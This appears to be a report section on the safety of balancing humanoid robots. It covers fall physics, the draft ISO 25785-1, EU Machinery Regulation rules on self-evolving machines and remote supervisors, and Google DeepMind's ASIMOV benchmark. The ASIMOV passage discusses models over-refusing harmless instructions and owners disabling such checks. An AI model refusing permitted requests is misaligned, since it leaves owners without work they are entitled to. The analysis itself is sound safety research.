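Cutting the power is a good last resort for an arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes lock the joints and hold it in place. A humanoid balances by constantly shifting its weight and moving its feet, which it cannot do without power.

A robot that has to balance to stay upright can fall to the floor within about two seconds of losing control. This rough estimate treats the robot as a weight on a rigid pole, 90 centimetres above the floor and leaning by one degree when control stops. After one second, it leans by about 14 degrees. A 60-kilogram robot lands with roughly the energy of a 5-kilogram weight dropped from eleven metres.

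The designer can keep the power on during a stop and let the robot stand or kneel, but then the balance software helps protect people, so it would need the same kind of evidence as a safety function. That evidence is harder to provide for walking than for a switch. A wider base or wheels could instead keep the robot upright without power, although it would lose some of the advantages of legs. The designer can also keep people out of the area where the robot might fall, as a fence would.

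Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around industrial workplaces. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for a new standard. According to the proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that the project received formal approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028. According to ISO, the standard was a committee draft under consultation by June 2026. It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict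 public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in someone's home. A second part, on installing such robots for a particular job, is to follow.

### The European Union's new machinery law

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January in the original text. The Regulation does not cover ordinary road vehicles, so other laws apply to driverless taxis.

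Several provisions deal with machines that have "self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that changes through machine learning:

- The maker's risk assessment has to include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops in the way the maker intended.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even during learning, if this could create a hazard.
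- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine has to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

A maker may use machine learning in a safety function, but if that function is self-evolving, an outside body has to assess it. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is open to argument whether the term covers a network that the maker trains once and then freezes.

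The rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck inside a factory, come close to this report's idea of a person on call. The machine must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, use sensors that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risks require it. Where supervision is relevant, a remote supervisor receives information and alerts but need not watch all the time. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not operate if this supervisory function is inactive.

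The European Union's Regulation requires a working link to a supervisor but doesn't limit how many machines one supervisor may oversee. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions even when it is following the supervisor's orders. Designers must also avoid creating work that requires long periods of concentrated monitoring, which is a reason not to rely on someone watching a screen all day.

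In July 2026 the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation as part of a wider simplification of its AI rules. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), these requirements would otherwise have applied to machines through the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The amendment did not change the Regulation's own starting date.

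AI counts as high-risk under these rules only if safety depends on it and the machine belongs to a category that needs outside assessment. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet this threshold at present, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Software that only improves performance or convenience does not count, which gives makers a further reason to keep the learned policy separate from the safety functions.

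### Dangerous instructions

A robot can hurt someone without hitting anything. It could put a metal bowl in a microwave, mix two cleaning products that react to give off poisonous gas, or hand a child someone else's medicine. It might do any of these things slowly and gently, with nobody in its way, so a controller that checks only speed, distance and force would not stop it.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether AI models recognise such dangers. Its questions describe or show situations and ask whether an action would be desirable or safe. The team produced many of the questions from pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports. It also tested "constitutions", written rules that a model receives along with the question. With the best constitution, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time. A new version of the benchmark in September 2025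 added video and other types of question, and Google DeepMind reported that its own Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 model performed best.

The 84.3% score is far below the reliability of a safety function, although it doesn't show how often a working robot would fail, because the benchmark contains far more dangerous situations than an ordinary day at home. If a robot received 1,000 instructions, one of them dangerous, and its model judged safe and dangerous instructions correctly 84.3% of the time each, it would refuse about 157 harmless requests and still have roughly a one-in-six chance of carrying out the dangerous one.

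Stricter rules might catch more dangers, but they would also make the robot refuse more often, and its owner might then switch the check off. For some hazards, it is better to limit what the robot can do, for example by locking away medicines or giving it no access to the stove. This makes the robot less useful but does not depend on the model's judgement.

Governments are also starting to consider harms other than injury. In December 2026 China proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that covers privacy, emotional dependence and consent to intimate contact, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

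### Do the rules hold back safe machines?

Robot makers have some reasonable complaints. Until 2025, a small arm that could barely bruise anyone had to meet much the same requirements as one that could lift an engine. Companies that make balancing robots still have no dedicated standard to follow and may not have one until 2028. Standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators effectively force companies to comply, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3 (quoted in ZDNet Korea). Part 2 of ISO 10218 alone has more than 250 pages, which is a heavier burden for a start-up than for a large manufacturer. In January 2026, several industry groups called for a delay to the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions (CEMA, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026).

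Existing standards do allow new designs, however, including fenceless robots. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS had certified its MR-1 arm for fast work without a fence. The arm moves at up to 10 metres per second, detects objects around it and slows down as needed, and all its safety functions are at level d. The announcement is the maker's own and includes no injury or productivity figures.

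People are still needed nearby largely because makers have not published evidence that robots are safe without them. None of the factory humanoid projects described above came with figures on human intervention, and few makers report near misses. Ando proposes that every robotics paper include a short card listing the number and type of interventions, the safety monitor used and the conditions the tests left out. A team that had not measured something would write "not measured". The card would take little effort to complete and make it much easier to tell a safe robot from one that has avoided accidents by chance.

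Injury records are not yet enough to determine whether robots can work safely without supervision. The US count of robot-related deaths ends in 2017 and mostly covers stationary machines, so it provides almost no information about humanoids with learned policies. Regulators can still give permission where the evidence is good and withhold it elsewhere, as California did when it allowed Waymo on city streets but barred it from freeways.

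Safety rules do not seem to be the main obstacle to unsupervised work for fixed arms. The missing standard for balancing robots is an obstacle, but even if ISO finished it, evidence about falls and interventions would still be lacking. Looser rules would also do little to reduce the number of people on call, because a safety function protects people mostly by stopping the robot, and someone still has to come and help if the policy cannot resume after the stop.
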